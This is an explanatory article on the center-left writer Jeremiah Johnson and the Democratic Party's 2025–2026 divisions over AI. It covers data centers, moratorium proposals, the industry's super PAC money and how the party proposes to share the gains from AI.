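# Jeremiah Johnson's advice to the Democratic Party on AI

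## Who is Jeremiah Johnson, and what AI debate among Democrats did he enter?

Jeremiah Johnson is an American writer and political organizer on the center-left of the Democratic Party. He co-founded the Center for New Liberalism, an advocacy group with local chapters across the United States, and hosts its New Liberal Podcast. He also writes Infinite Scroll, a newsletter about the internet, social media and politics, and is a contributing writer at The Dispatch, a center-right online magazine.

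In late 2025 Democrats began to argue in public about artificial intelligence (AI). Some party leaders wanted the investment and construction jobs it brought, while others wanted to campaign against the companies building it. Johnson entered the debate with views on growth, populism and technology that he had been presenting to Democrats for years.

### From a Reddit forum to Washington

Johnson studied statistics and worked as a data scientist in consumer research before politics became his job. In 2017, he and a student named Colin Mortimer took over r/neoliberal, a politics forum on Reddit, according to Logue's profile for The Dispatch, *The New Liberals' Mission to Reorient the Democratic Party*. By then, "neoliberal" was mostly an insult that people on the left used for defenders of free markets and global trade. The two men adopted it half as a joke. "You're always steeped in irony,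 but you also kind of mean it," Johnson told Linda Kinstler for *The New Old Liberals*, a 2024 profile in the Columbia Journalism Review.

The jokes drew a following, and in 2018 Johnson and Mortimer began running a political group, the Neoliberal Project, on volunteer labor, small donations and sticker sales. In 2020 the project became part of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank in Washington, and the pair became the project's first full-time employees. When the project later changed its name, Johnson and two colleagues explained in an email to supporters, *Our New Website and a New(ish) Name*, that they did not want "arguments over nomenclature" to distract from the defense of liberalism. On a live stream that Kinstler watched, Johnson said more bluntly that "neoliberal" was a great word for fights on the internet but didn't help recruit members of Congress.

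The group is still small. CJR counted eleven thousand members and fifty-five chapters in 2024. Most members were young, white, well-educated men, and the money came from a political action committee whose head was also the think tank's executive director. When someone at a chapter meeting wondered whether the group's endorsement might hurt a candidate, the chapter's leader replied that it didn't carry much weight. The group's best claim to influence is on housing. It runs a mock tournament for the title of "Chief Neoliberal Shill," and in 2020 a housing analyst paired against Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, used the contest to press for looser limits on building. Polis promised to sign such bills and did so four years later. Mortimer thinks the contest helped "on the margins." Johnson's standing among Democrats therefore rests on his arguments and his audience, since he has no bloc of votes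 to offer.

### New liberalism and abundance

Johnson uses "liberalism" to mean the older philosophical tradition of free speech, open markets, equality before the law and democratic institutions. He told Kinstler that the Center exists to help elect Democrats and to keep them committed to "liberalism and not some other ism." He calls his liberalism "new" because he thinks every era has had to remake the tradition, and that this one must do so against both a right that threatens democracy and a revived socialist left. He dislikes the word "moderate" because to him it suggests someone who doesn't believe in much. He plainly isn't moderate on some subjects. He would scrap zoning rules that block new homes, expand foreign trade and admit many more immigrants. The group also calls for a carbon tax and a robust social safety net on its membership card.

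The Center hands out a sticker listing nine core ideas. Logue quotes several, including two that bear directly on AI, "a tech-optimist society" and "pragmatism over populism." The populism in question is mostly economic, the kind that sets ordinary people against billionaires and large companies. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, a political scientist and podcaster, Johnson argued that it does so well because social media reward the most extreme version of any message, so a story about oligarchs looting a burning world will always spread further than one about manageable problems. As a result, he said, the public believes things are far worse than the data show. His main example was Generation Z, whose members own homes at a higher rate than millennials did at the same age, though nearly everyone assumes the opposite.

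Mounk objected that people were telling pollsters crime was rising long before social media existed, so the platforms can't be the whole explanation. Johnson conceded that the job market for new entrants looked "a little grim" and that better messaging would never be enough, because people eventually notice whether their lives are improving.

That second point involves abundance, the center-left program of removing obstacles to building housing, energy and technology. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "the abundance agenda" in early 2022, after standing in a long line in the cold for a Covid test and concluding that policy had caused the shortage. In 2025 Thompson and Ezra Klein of The New York Times published a book called *Abundance*. Many members of Johnson's forum had been pushing the same ideas well before that.

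Johnson set out his own version shortly before the book appeared, in *Neither Trump Nor Democrats Care About American Prosperity*, an essay for The UnPopulist, a liberal online magazine. He defined the idea as more of everything that lets a society flourish, from homes and transit to "research and innovation," and he faulted both parties for failing to deliver it. He argued that Donald Trump's hostility to immigration and trade would slow growth, and he treated Trump's opposition to automating the ports as a clear case of economic nationalism turning a politician against useful technology. Democrats, he wrote, passed large spending bills with so many side requirements that little got built. His example was the Biden administration's $42 billion rural broadband program, which by his account had connected nobody by January 2025. He was equally critical of Democratic cities that had refused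 for decades to permit enough housing.

He took the political objections most seriously. Some critics thought abundance would not win elections. Another, Thomas Hochman, had written in *The New Atlantis* that each party would take only the half it already liked, spending for the left and deregulation for the right. Johnson conceded that this was sometimes true, but pointed to exceptions such as Polis, a Democrat who cuts regulations, and the Republican senators who voted in 2022 for federal funding for semiconductor research and manufacturing. A few exceptions do not show that a party will follow them, and the essay ends with neither party having adopted abundance.

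In March 2025 Johnson interviewed Thompson for an hour on the New Liberal Podcast. He wrote in *Infinite Scroll* that they discussed why the movement matters, where it came from and "how it can succeed politically," and called it one of his favorite episodes in a while. He was an ally who wanted to help the program win. By June he was writing about the quarrel the book had started on the left, and asking in a Bluesky post what people were "really fighting about when we fight about Abundance."

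### How Johnson approaches technology policy

Johnson has mostly leaned against new restrictions on technology. The Progressive Policy Institute's page on him lists two op-eds from 2023 on the subject. One, for the USA Today Network, urged Joe Biden to stay "above the populist anti-tech fray," and the other, for Foreign Policy, called Europe's curbs on technology companies "a double-edged sword." In October 2025 he advised parents to give children a tablet as early as age three or four.

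Johnson does criticize tech companies, though. In the summer of 2025, he complained that Facebook had started out promising human connection and that its parent, Meta, now designs its apps to keep people scrolling through videos alone. His newsletter also carried an item on "our grim AI future" the same week he wrote about the abundance quarrel.

Johnson's interview with Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, shows most clearly how he weighs a particular rule. Auchincloss and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had introduced the Parents Over Platforms Act in December 2025. The bill would require app stores to pass users' age ranges to app developers, who could then give children a version suited to their age, according to the announcement from Auchincloss's office (2025). Auchincloss wants the operating system to check ages once so that each app doesn't have to, according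 to the Center for New Liberalism's summary of *Putting Parents over Platforms*.

When Johnson shared the episode with his newsletter's readers in February 2026, he wrote that he had been skeptical of many past efforts to regulate child safety online and saw several ways they "could go very badly." But he was also "increasingly skeptical of the idea that we should simply do nothing," and he judged this bill more nuanced than its rivals and less likely to do damage. The bill concerns phones and app stores, so his view of it doesn't establish what he would want for AI. In this case, he started out suspicious of a new rule, asked what harm it would do, and then accepted that a narrow one might be better than none.

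### Two camps in the party

Auchincloss, the guest, belonged to the wing of the party that had turned against the technology industry. He and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut appear in The Bulwark's *Dems to America*, a December 2025 report on this shift. Murphy predicted that AI would be the biggest issue in politics for a decade and warned of a coming disaster for children and jobs. Auchincloss wanted Democrats to defend life offline against what he calls "digital dopamine," the endless feeds, pornography and gambling that keep people on their screens.

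Other Democrats were courting the same industry. At the end of 2025, Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* described the two positions through the politicians who might run for president on them. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania promised that his state would help "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy." Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan celebrated an OpenAI data center, a building full of computers that train or run AI models and use large amounts of electricity. Whitmer expected it to bring 2,500 union construction jobs, more than 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 more in the surrounding community. The number of jobs helps explain the enthusiasm, but most of the work at the site ends when the building is finished, which helps explain the doubts.

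On the other side, Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Ro Khanna of California wanted strict regulation and protection for workers whom AI might displace, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a halt to new data centers. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, made the electoral case most bluntly, writing, "One road back for Democrats is to oppose the AI industry."

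Unions, which might have decided the matter for many Democrats, were also split. The Laborers' International Union, a construction union, said data centers were coming and union labor should build them. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, demanded a human operator in every self-driving truck. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania backed the Teamsters. When Axios asked whether Shapiro agreed, his spokesperson declined to say.

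AI companies and investors complicated the debate further when they began to fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would spend millions against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who champions AI regulation. The Bulwark reported that some Democrats feared becoming the next target and remembered how heavily the cryptocurrency industry had spent against its critics in 2024.

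### Trump and the technology companies

Silicon Valley was close to the Democratic Party under Barack Obama. The relationship soured under Joe Biden, whose administration brought antitrust cases against the largest tech companies, and in 2024 much of the industry moved toward Donald Trump. Trump then seated technology executives prominently at his inauguration, took millions of dollars from them for a new White House ballroom, and signed an order to speed up AI development.

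He also took their side on the legal question that mattered most to them, whether states could write their own AI rules. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to pass federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' rules, and failed both times. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026) reports.

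This made the choice easy for the party's populists. The president had tied himself to an industry many voters distrusted, and Democrats only had to take the other side. "They literally bought the White House," Auchincloss said of the companies. The alliance also had Republican critics. Florida governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI Bill of Rights that same month, according to a New York Times column that HeraldNet reprinted.

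Democrats who favored the industry drew a different lesson. An unnamed House staffer quoted in Axios's *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) said that condemning data centers carried as much political risk as reward, because it could make the party look "as myopic and one-sided as Republicans are." Some also worried about losing their remaining support in Silicon Valley. Riki Parikh, an AI safety lobbyist, recommended following the example of Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, whose campaign ad combined concern about jobs with a promise that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot."

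### The fight over the House commission

On December 9, 2025, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, gave the disagreement a specific focus by announcing a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which would meet through 2026 and develop policy "in partnership with the innovation community." Zoe Lofgren's office's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) names three co-chairs: Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and the caucus's vice chair, Ted Lieu of California. Lofgren, whose California district lies in Silicon Valley, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined them ex officio.

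Criticism began the same day. Shaw and Moore (2025), in *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, reported for the investigative site Sludge that Gottheimer held as much as tens of millions of dollars in technology stock. He had also co-sponsored a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules. Lofgren ranked second among sitting House Democrats in career fundraising from the internet industry.

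On January 8, 2026, the day the co-chairs first met with Jeffries, the Revolving Door Project and eleven other organizations wrote to him in protest. Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) called the appointments a threat to the party's ability to "champion the popular cause of AI regulation" in the midterm elections, and asked for members with pro-worker and pro-consumer records. Much of the case rested on donations, shareholdings and family ties, which show closeness to an industry but do not prove what a legislator will do. The more direct evidence was that Lofgren had opposed an AI safety bill in California and that Gottheimer had said House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs."

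Lieu did not really dispute the second point. He told Axios that the commission aimed to get a federal standard through Congress, and that he was asking the White House and the companies whether they would rather have rules from seventeen states or from one legislature. Foushee had promised "clear, enforceable rules of the road" when the commission began, and Pallone had said that Congress should learn from state and local laws. So both sides were offering regulation, but they disagreed about whether a national law should replace the states' laws and whether people on good terms with the industry could be trusted to write it.

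## What does Johnson advise Democrats to do about AI, and why?

Johnson's few known comments on AI are some newsletter headlines and posts from 2025 and two podcast episodes from the spring of 2026. None is an essay that sets out a program for the Democratic Party. The Center for New Liberalism released 35 episodes of *The New Liberal Podcast* between mid-July 2025 and May 8, 2026, and only those two, which came out eight days apart, have AI or data centers in the title.

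Johnson's comments on AI, read alongside his views on growth and populism, support only modest advice to Democrats, which is to check frightening claims about AI before repeating them and to stay open to particular rules. Anything more detailed is an inference from his positions on other subjects.

### Checking the scary stories

Johnson's first known argument about AI was about the word "slop," a common insult for low-quality material made with AI. In May 2025 he published an *Infinite Scroll* piece called "Stop Calling Everything Slop," subtitled "The degradation of a once-useful term." He seems to have thought the word named something real before people stretched it to cover whatever they disliked. He still used it himself that June, in Bluesky posts advertising a newsletter that covered "YouTube's slop problems" and "serious developments in AI copyright law."

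He discussed data centers a year later in the Center for New Liberalism's *How Worried Are you About Data Centers?*, released on May 8, 2026. The Center introduced the episode by citing "incredible demand" for data centers, driven by the digital economy and especially AI, and listing "scary stories" that they are stealing land, consuming water and making people sick. The guest, Andy Masley, was there to sort true claims from false ones, explain why people fall for misinformation, and say what he does worry about.

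This is the closest Johnson's show has come to describing reflexive opposition to AI. On this account, the mistake is believing a claim because it is alarming and familiar. Johnson made the same point to Mounk about economic pessimism. He objects partly because he thinks liberals should care whether what they say is true, and partly because a false belief about water could stop a useful building from being built.

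Masley taught high school physics for seven years and then became a well-known critic of environmental panic over data centers. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that a data center's water and electricity use should be compared with that of other industries, because a figure in gallons means little to most people until they see what a farm or a factory uses. He accepts some complaints, though. The introduction to *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), an episode of another podcast, says that data centers produce noise and air pollution and that large construction projects occasionally disrupt nearby water supplies.

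These are Masley's arguments, and inviting him doesn't commit Johnson to all of them. If Democrats adopted them, they would be assuming that opposition comes mainly from factual mistakes. Some of it probably does, but a resident who objects to the noise or doesn't want to help an AI company grow isn't making a factual mistake about water. Comparisons between industries can also miss local problems, since a data center that uses little water by national standards may still use too much for one town's wells.

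### Regulation and the industry's money

A week before the Masley episode, Johnson interviewed Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the industry's super PAC was targeting. In the Center for New Liberalism's *Abundance and AI FT. Alex Bores*, they discussed abundance, Johnson's favorite program, along with affordability, how a member of Congress from a safe Democratic district can be most effective, and why "AI giants" were attacking Bores so much.

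In a sympathetic introduction, the Center blamed the attacks on "tech billionaires" who objected to "his efforts to regulate AI," wording that an economic populist could have used. An October 2025 episode of Johnson's show had taken a similar line on "right wing, Trump-aligned billionaires" taking over major media outlets. So Johnson is willing to criticize rich men who use their money for political ends, but he objects when populists use them to explain everything.

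None of this amounts to an endorsement of the policies of Bores, who went on to lose the Democratic primary (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Johnson has no documented position on the bills Bores championed or on whether federal law should override states' AI rules. He judged Auchincloss's child-safety bill by the harm it might do, which is a better guide to his views. Applied to AI, that test would favor narrow rules aimed at a specific harm. The test requires foreseeing the harm, which is easier with children's phones than with a technology whose abilities change every few months.

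This matters most for catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI systems. Neither episode's introduction mentions these risks, and the newsletter headline about "our grim AI future" doesn't show what Johnson feared. There is also no sign that he changed his mind about AI during 2026. The Bores and Masley interviews don't necessarily conflict, since a Democrat could want both tighter rules for AI models and fewer myths about data centers.

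### Voters, workers and Republicans

Johnson cares about what wins elections. In December 2025 he interviewed Simon Bazelon, lead author of *Deciding to Win*, a report arguing that the party needs to moderate. In February 2026 he asked Sarah Longwell, The Bulwark's publisher, what swing voters say in her focus groups. Neither episode's introduction mentions AI, and he is not known to have offered polling or election evidence that a friendlier position on AI would gain Democrats votes.

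An episode about taxes shows his attitude to popular causes more clearly. In March 2026 he asked Ben Ritz whether Democrats had a problem with "slopulism," a blend of "slop" and "populism." Democratic senators were proposing large tax cuts for the middle and upper middle class. The episode's introduction included the point that tax cuts are always popular with the people who receive them, followed by the question "but are they a good idea?" The same question applies to halting data center construction, because a candidate could learn something from public support about the votes at stake but very little about whether a halt would do any good.

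Ritz thought the tax cuts were both bad policy and politically dangerous, so Democrats could avoid both problems by dropping them. With data centers, however, a candidate may have to choose between good policy and public opinion. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center in their area. Johnson's approach therefore also depends on candidates being able to persuade some of these opponents or survive disagreeing with them.

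Johnson has less to offer workers who fear that AI will take their jobs. The closest he has come to the subject is criticizing Trump over port automation. That criticism and the Center's support for a safety net suggest letting useful automation go ahead and helping the people it displaces, but he has no known proposal for retraining, wage insurance or anything else designed for AI. The weak point of this approach is timing, because a dockworker loses a paycheck at once while the gains from a cheaper port spread slowly across millions of customers. The safety net therefore has to be in place before the port is automated.

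Johnson's most useful material on Republicans concerns electricity. In July 2025, soon after Trump signed his large tax and spending law, the podcast called it "terrible on energy policy" and brought on Elan Sykes, who directs energy and climate policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, to explain how it would make energy more expensive and more polluting. Two months later, Johnson interviewed Representative Josh Harder, founder of the Build America Caucus, about building more housing, infrastructure and energy. Neither episode's introduction mentions data centers, but a Democrat could easily draw on both episodes to argue that Republicans are encouraging an industry that needs enormous amounts of power while making power harder to supply. That argument would let the party criticize Trump's AI policy without opposing AI.

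### An illustration: a proposed local data center

The following example is invented, and the candidate's answers are inferred from Johnson's approach. Suppose a company wants to build a data center in a county where a Democrat is running for Congress. Residents have heard that the data center would drain the water supply. The local utility delivers 20 million gallons a day, and the company is asking for 400,000.

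The candidate would first tell residents that the project would take 2 percent of the county's water, and name a local farm or factory that uses a similar amount. The candidate would then check for other problems, such as whether demand peaks in August, when the reservoir is lowest, or whether the site would draw on the same wells as the houses next door. If so, the fear was exaggerated but the residents still have a problem, and the company should have to solve it before it gets a permit.

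The candidate would also call for limits on noise and air pollution that the county can measure and enforce. They would seek new power supply and faster grid connections, so that the data center doesn't compete with households for existing electricity. If the project met those conditions, the candidate would support it openly and claim credit for the tax revenue and construction work. Given Johnson's complaint about Democratic spending bills, the candidate would need to limit the number of conditions, because a permit with thirty of them could end up like the broadband program that connected nobody.

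Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, took a very different position at a rally in front of a data center site in Saline Township. OPB reported him saying that officials "cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails." El-Sayed's rule is easier to explain at a rally, and it doesn't require a county board to outbargain a company with far better lawyers. The invented candidate's answer would let a good project go ahead without waiting for Congress, but it would work only if local officials could get accurate figures from the company and were willing to turn it down.

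## How does his advice differ from that of other liberals and progressives?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to write into national law El-Sayed's rule that federal guardrails must come before data centers. Other Democrats would tax AI companies, make them pay for power lines, regulate their most advanced models or simply campaign against them. Johnson is not known to have replied to any of these people on AI, although he did interview one of them, Alex Bores. Where he would agree or disagree with them has to be inferred from his record on growth, populism and regulation.

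### Halting construction

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*, 2026). The pause would apply to sites above 20 megawatts, according to a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before*. Twenty megawatts is roughly the average electricity demand of 16,000 American homes. Companies could still build small facilities, but not the large ones AI developers want.

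The pause has no end date and would lift only when Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. The best argument for the bill is that this condition would give companies a reason to help get a law passed. At present they can keep building while Congress argues, so delay costs them little, but under a moratorium it would be expensive. The sponsors give a milder explanation, that the pause would buy time to create strong federal rules, Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

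The obvious risk is that Congress passes nothing for years. According to the Washington Examiner piece, the sponsors and other Democrats have themselves helped to block a federal framework. Their positions are largely consistent, since Republicans' attempts in 2025 would have overridden state rules, and a Democrat can oppose that while wanting a stricter law. But the failure of those attempts shows how hard the condition would be to meet.

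In The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, a writer from rural North Carolina supports a moratorium but dislikes how its sponsors argue for it. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez talk about redistribution, lost jobs and climate justice, while people at county meetings mostly talk about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. Many of those people are conservatives. A Republican state representative led a bipartisan moratorium effort in Michigan, and the Missouri Farm Bureau wants rural residents to control building on farmland. The writer thinks these opponents of data centers all believe that the people who must live with a decision should have the strongest say in it, and fears that progressives will break up the coalition by branding it as theirs.

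This argument would probably trouble Johnson more than anything in the bill, because it is also the argument for restrictive zoning. Neighbors who block apartment buildings believe they should decide what goes up next door, and Johnson has spent years fighting the rules that let them. The cases differ in that apartments mostly serve people who will live in the town, while a data center's customers may never visit the county. But he would still have to explain why residents should be able to veto one and not the other, or neither.

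Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Senator Fetterman object that a moratorium would surrender America's lead in AI to China. The New Republic writer answers that China is also struggling with what AI will do to its people, and that many countries are waiting for someone to take a credible first step toward joint rules. That answer depends on China following, and while Sanders has proposed working with China on AI safety, a halt on American construction would not oblige Beijing to cooperate.

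The idea of a data center moratorium has still spread quickly. In a February statement, Sen. Bernie Sanders said people had seen his proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier, and noted that Denver's mayor had just announced a moratorium. New York later passed a one-year halt on the largest data centers. Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* reports that even Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and an ex officio member of Jeffries's AI commission, proposed his own nationwide moratorium.

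In August 2026 Sanders went well beyond data centers and called on AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed. One answered directly, about half didn't respond, and none embraced the idea, though almost none criticized it. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that she leads the moratorium bill in the House but otherwise declined to comment.

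The argument for stopping is that if a company builds a system it can't control, a law passed afterward may come too late. Only Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came close to a rebuttal, telling Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Johnson judges rules one at a time, which doesn't clearly answer Sanders.

### Running against the industry

The Revolving Door Project wants Democrats to treat the AI industry itself as an opponent. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis and Max Moran made that case in *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (The American Prospect, 2025), six months before the moratorium bill. They relied on a Quinnipiac poll in which households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives by three to one, while people earning under $50,000 expected more harm than good by two to one.

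Gyauch-Lewis and Moran concluded that excitement about AI was mostly limited to elites, and that an unpopular party could recover by fighting rich executives over utility bills. In their plan, local candidates would oppose giveaways to unwanted data centers, candidates in states with large technology industries would promise to police the companies, and the national party would call for hearings and legislation. They acknowledged that some kinds of AI are worthwhile, but saw no "political or ethical upside" in helping the current boom.

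Johnson would object to the populism, and he would probably want to check the numbers. Gyauch-Lewis and Moran wrote that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, enough for 120 homes for a year. That is not much for a model that OpenAI trained once and could then run for any number of customers. Their figure for Meta is more serious, since its AI chips use about as much power each year as 341,000 homes. They also cited a projection that AI would go from 1 or 2 percent of the world's energy use to 21 percent by 2030. Its share would have to grow at least tenfold in about five years, so a candidate should be wary of repeating that projection in a debate.

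Other parts of their case are harder to answer, such as their report that 32 states had passed tax exemptions for data centers, which cost billions in revenue. A Democrat who backs a local project for its tax revenue, as Johnson's approach would allow, needs to find out whether the state has already exempted it from those taxes.

Critics are also suspicious of Johnson's allies. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* singles out Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who went from AI lobbying to launching a centrist group aligned with abundance. The article presents her as typical of the support for AI that has been part of abundance thinking since before Thompson coined the phrase. Johnson does believe in abundance and is optimistic about technology. But he and his forum were campaigning for more housing years before AI companies became a force in elections,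 so lobbying is a poor explanation of how he came to those views.

### The quarrel over taking AI seriously

Gyauch-Lewis and Moran also wrote that progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had begun to slow, and that the industry might crash. In early 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans attacked this kind of dismissal in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He complained that left-wing writers had convinced themselves that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

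Kagan-Kans mainly argued against the idea that a language model is only a fancy autocomplete. The best-known version of this idea dates from 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors compared such models to "stochastic parrots" that produce fluent text without understanding it. He accepted that the models learn by predicting the next word, but argued that to do this well across an enormous range of text, they have to build some representation of the world the text describes. Developers also train newer models in other ways, such as rewarding answers that people prefer and having the models work through problems step by step. So the first stage of training is a poor guide to what the finished system can do.

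He compared the mistake to a familiar argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide can't matter much because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. People who make that argument overlook how the gas absorbs heat.

Kagan-Kans also noticed that critics tend to hold two beliefs that are hard to reconcile, that bosses are about to replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. He thought this led to political passivity, because if AI is a bubble, nobody needs to regulate it or prepare for it. He granted that the left had reasons to distrust the technology industry, which had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency and whose leaders keep warning that AI might destroy the world while they build it.

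Some progressives agreed with him. The newsletter Progressives for AI called his headline "mostly correct," and Bracy argued in *The Critics are Right* that progressives could still define the politics of AI if they settled on a consistent message. Another critic disagreed in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* and described Transformer as an "effective altruist" newsletter, referring to a movement that worries a great deal about AI catastrophes. A historian commenting on the original essay said that scholars in the humanities mostly accept that the models work but worry about students getting them before they have learned basic skills.

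Kagan-Kans was right about the technology. He pointed out that the magazine N+1 had predicted a stall in AI progress just weeks before three much stronger models came out in late 2025, and the Revolving Door Project's forecast of a slowdown was wrong for the same reason. But his essay is less useful as a guide to the Democratic Party, as he partly admits, because most of his examples come from magazines, academics and social media, and he found politicians more alert than intellectuals. Sanders's call to stop makes sense only if AI is powerful. The Revolving Door Project's political argument doesn't depend on AI being a bubble either, because workers have more to fear from AI that can do their jobs.

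Johnson wants to check alarming stories about data centers. The comforting story that AI is just autocomplete would need the same checking, so he has good reason to side with Kagan-Kans. But he has said little about what AI can do or where it is heading, which is what Kagan-Kans wanted more people left of center to think about.

### Sharing the gains

Alex Jacquez, chief of policy and advocacy at the left-leaning economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, starts from the assumption that Kagan-Kans wanted the left to make. He told Perry Bacon of The New Republic that progressives have to accept that AI will be a huge force, that Democrats can't stop some people from losing their jobs to it, and that they should fight over who benefits. He would stop companies from using AI to raise prices. For people who lose their jobs, he prefers a federal job guarantee (public work for anyone who wants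 it) to a universal basic income, because he thinks most people want to earn their living.

Several elected Democrats have proposed parts of such a program, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. Ro Khanna's "Work for America" plan would hire a million people for public works and technology training. Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed his own AI tax. The head of California's labor federation called Khanna's plan "way more developed" than an executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom, which unions had criticized for doing little more than studying the problem.

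Like Jacquez, Johnson would let useful automation go ahead and rely on government to help the people it hurts. They would probably disagree about the cost. When Ben Ritz came on Johnson's show to criticize the Democrats' tax cuts, one of his complaints was that the budget math didn't work, according to the Center for New Liberalism. The same question applies to Khanna's million jobs. If each cost $70,000 a year in wages, benefits and materials, the program would cost $70 billion annually. The cost of a full job guarantee would have no upper limit, and it would climb fastest when AI was displacing the most workers, just as the government was losing their income taxes.

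Jacquez's side could answer that this is when people most need the work, and that a tax on AI companies would raise more money as those companies grew. Jacquez at least has a plan, and so has more to tell a worker who is about to be laid off than Johnson does.

### Building, with the industry paying

Emanuel's own answer to "then what?" is closer to Johnson's politics than anything from Sanders or the Revolving Door Project. He wants permitting reform to speed up the building of new energy supply, and he wants the companies that run the largest data centers to pay for upgrades to the energy system. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker support a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs.

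Such a rule is useful because a utility that builds lines and substations for a new customer can often spread the cost across everyone's bills. If it spent $300 million to serve one data center and divided that among 500,000 households, each would eventually pay $600. Charging the company instead removes one of the best reasons to oppose the project. It also tests whether the data center is worth building, since a company that won't pay for its own power connection probably doesn't value the site much.

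Politicians who welcomed data centers also had a practical argument, that if companies were going to build them somewhere, local people might as well get the jobs and tax revenue. But moderates became less welcoming during 2026. Josh Shapiro had promised that Pennsylvania would help beat China, but his administration now rails against "irresponsible" data centers. Illinois governor JB Pritzker revoked tax breaks for data centers. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona told Axios there should be no data centers "in communities that don't want them," which would give every community the kind of veto that Johnson fights on housing.

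The center of the party is still working out its position on AI. In July, former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left view of AI before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). They planned to start with listening sessions around the country. A month later, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) called the party's lack of a vision "a failure of leadership." In November, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported another effort to find a response to voters' concerns. Johnson would fit comfortably into any of these discussions. He would mainly insist on the permitting half of Emanuel's answer, because making companies pay for new power is of limited use if nobody can get permission to build it.

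### Preparing for dangerous models

Alex Bores focuses more on what AI systems might do than on where companies put the data centers that run them. In Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, he explains that his framework for federal policy includes "active conversation with China and anyone else" developing AI, and serious resources for contingency plans, such as a kill switch in case AI development turns catastrophic. Planning ahead is sensible because a government can't design a kill switch during an emergency. He rejects what he calls the federal government's "let it rip" approach. He and Sanders both want to talk to China, but Bores would prepare for dangerous systems, while Sanders would have companies stop building them.

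Bores also makes an argument about electricity that Johnson could have made on his podcast. He told Transformer that AI has brought almost unlimited private money to a grid that badly needs upgrading. But companies can get approval to buy power from old coal and oil plants faster than they can connect a renewable source, so they choose the dirtier option. Faster connections would let them meet the same demand with cleaner power.

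He and Johnson agree on that point. But Johnson's openness to narrow rules is little evidence of whether he would support a kill switch, because a kill switch guards against a vaguely defined disaster.

### Does money explain the caution?

Many progressives think Democrats stay quiet about AI because they fear the industry's money. Technology leaders have put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, and the employee-led groups pushing for more oversight have far smaller budgets, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). In September, Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) included the complaint that candidates were avoiding a popular cause "for fear of unleashing attack ads." Casar has also worried that his colleagues are too nervous about the industry's spending. Sanders wants Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from AI groups,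 and has introduced an Abolish Super PACs Act.

Moderates have other explanations for their caution, including the political risk that a House staffer described to Axios in January. Most voters also ranked AI low among their concerns, apart from its effect on electricity bills, and parties seldom write new platforms for midterm elections. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster who considers the party's caution a serious mistake, speculated that presidential hopefuls might be waiting for the November results.

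The events of 2026 fit neither account perfectly. Shapiro, Pritzker and Pallone turned against data centers while the super PACs were raising money, which would be surprising if fear of the industry controlled what Democrats said. But the industry's most prominent target, Bores, had tried to regulate AI itself, and most of the possible presidential candidates avoided the question when Axios asked them about stopping the technology. They might have feared attack ads, or they might understandably not have known whether to halt a technology that is changing this fast.

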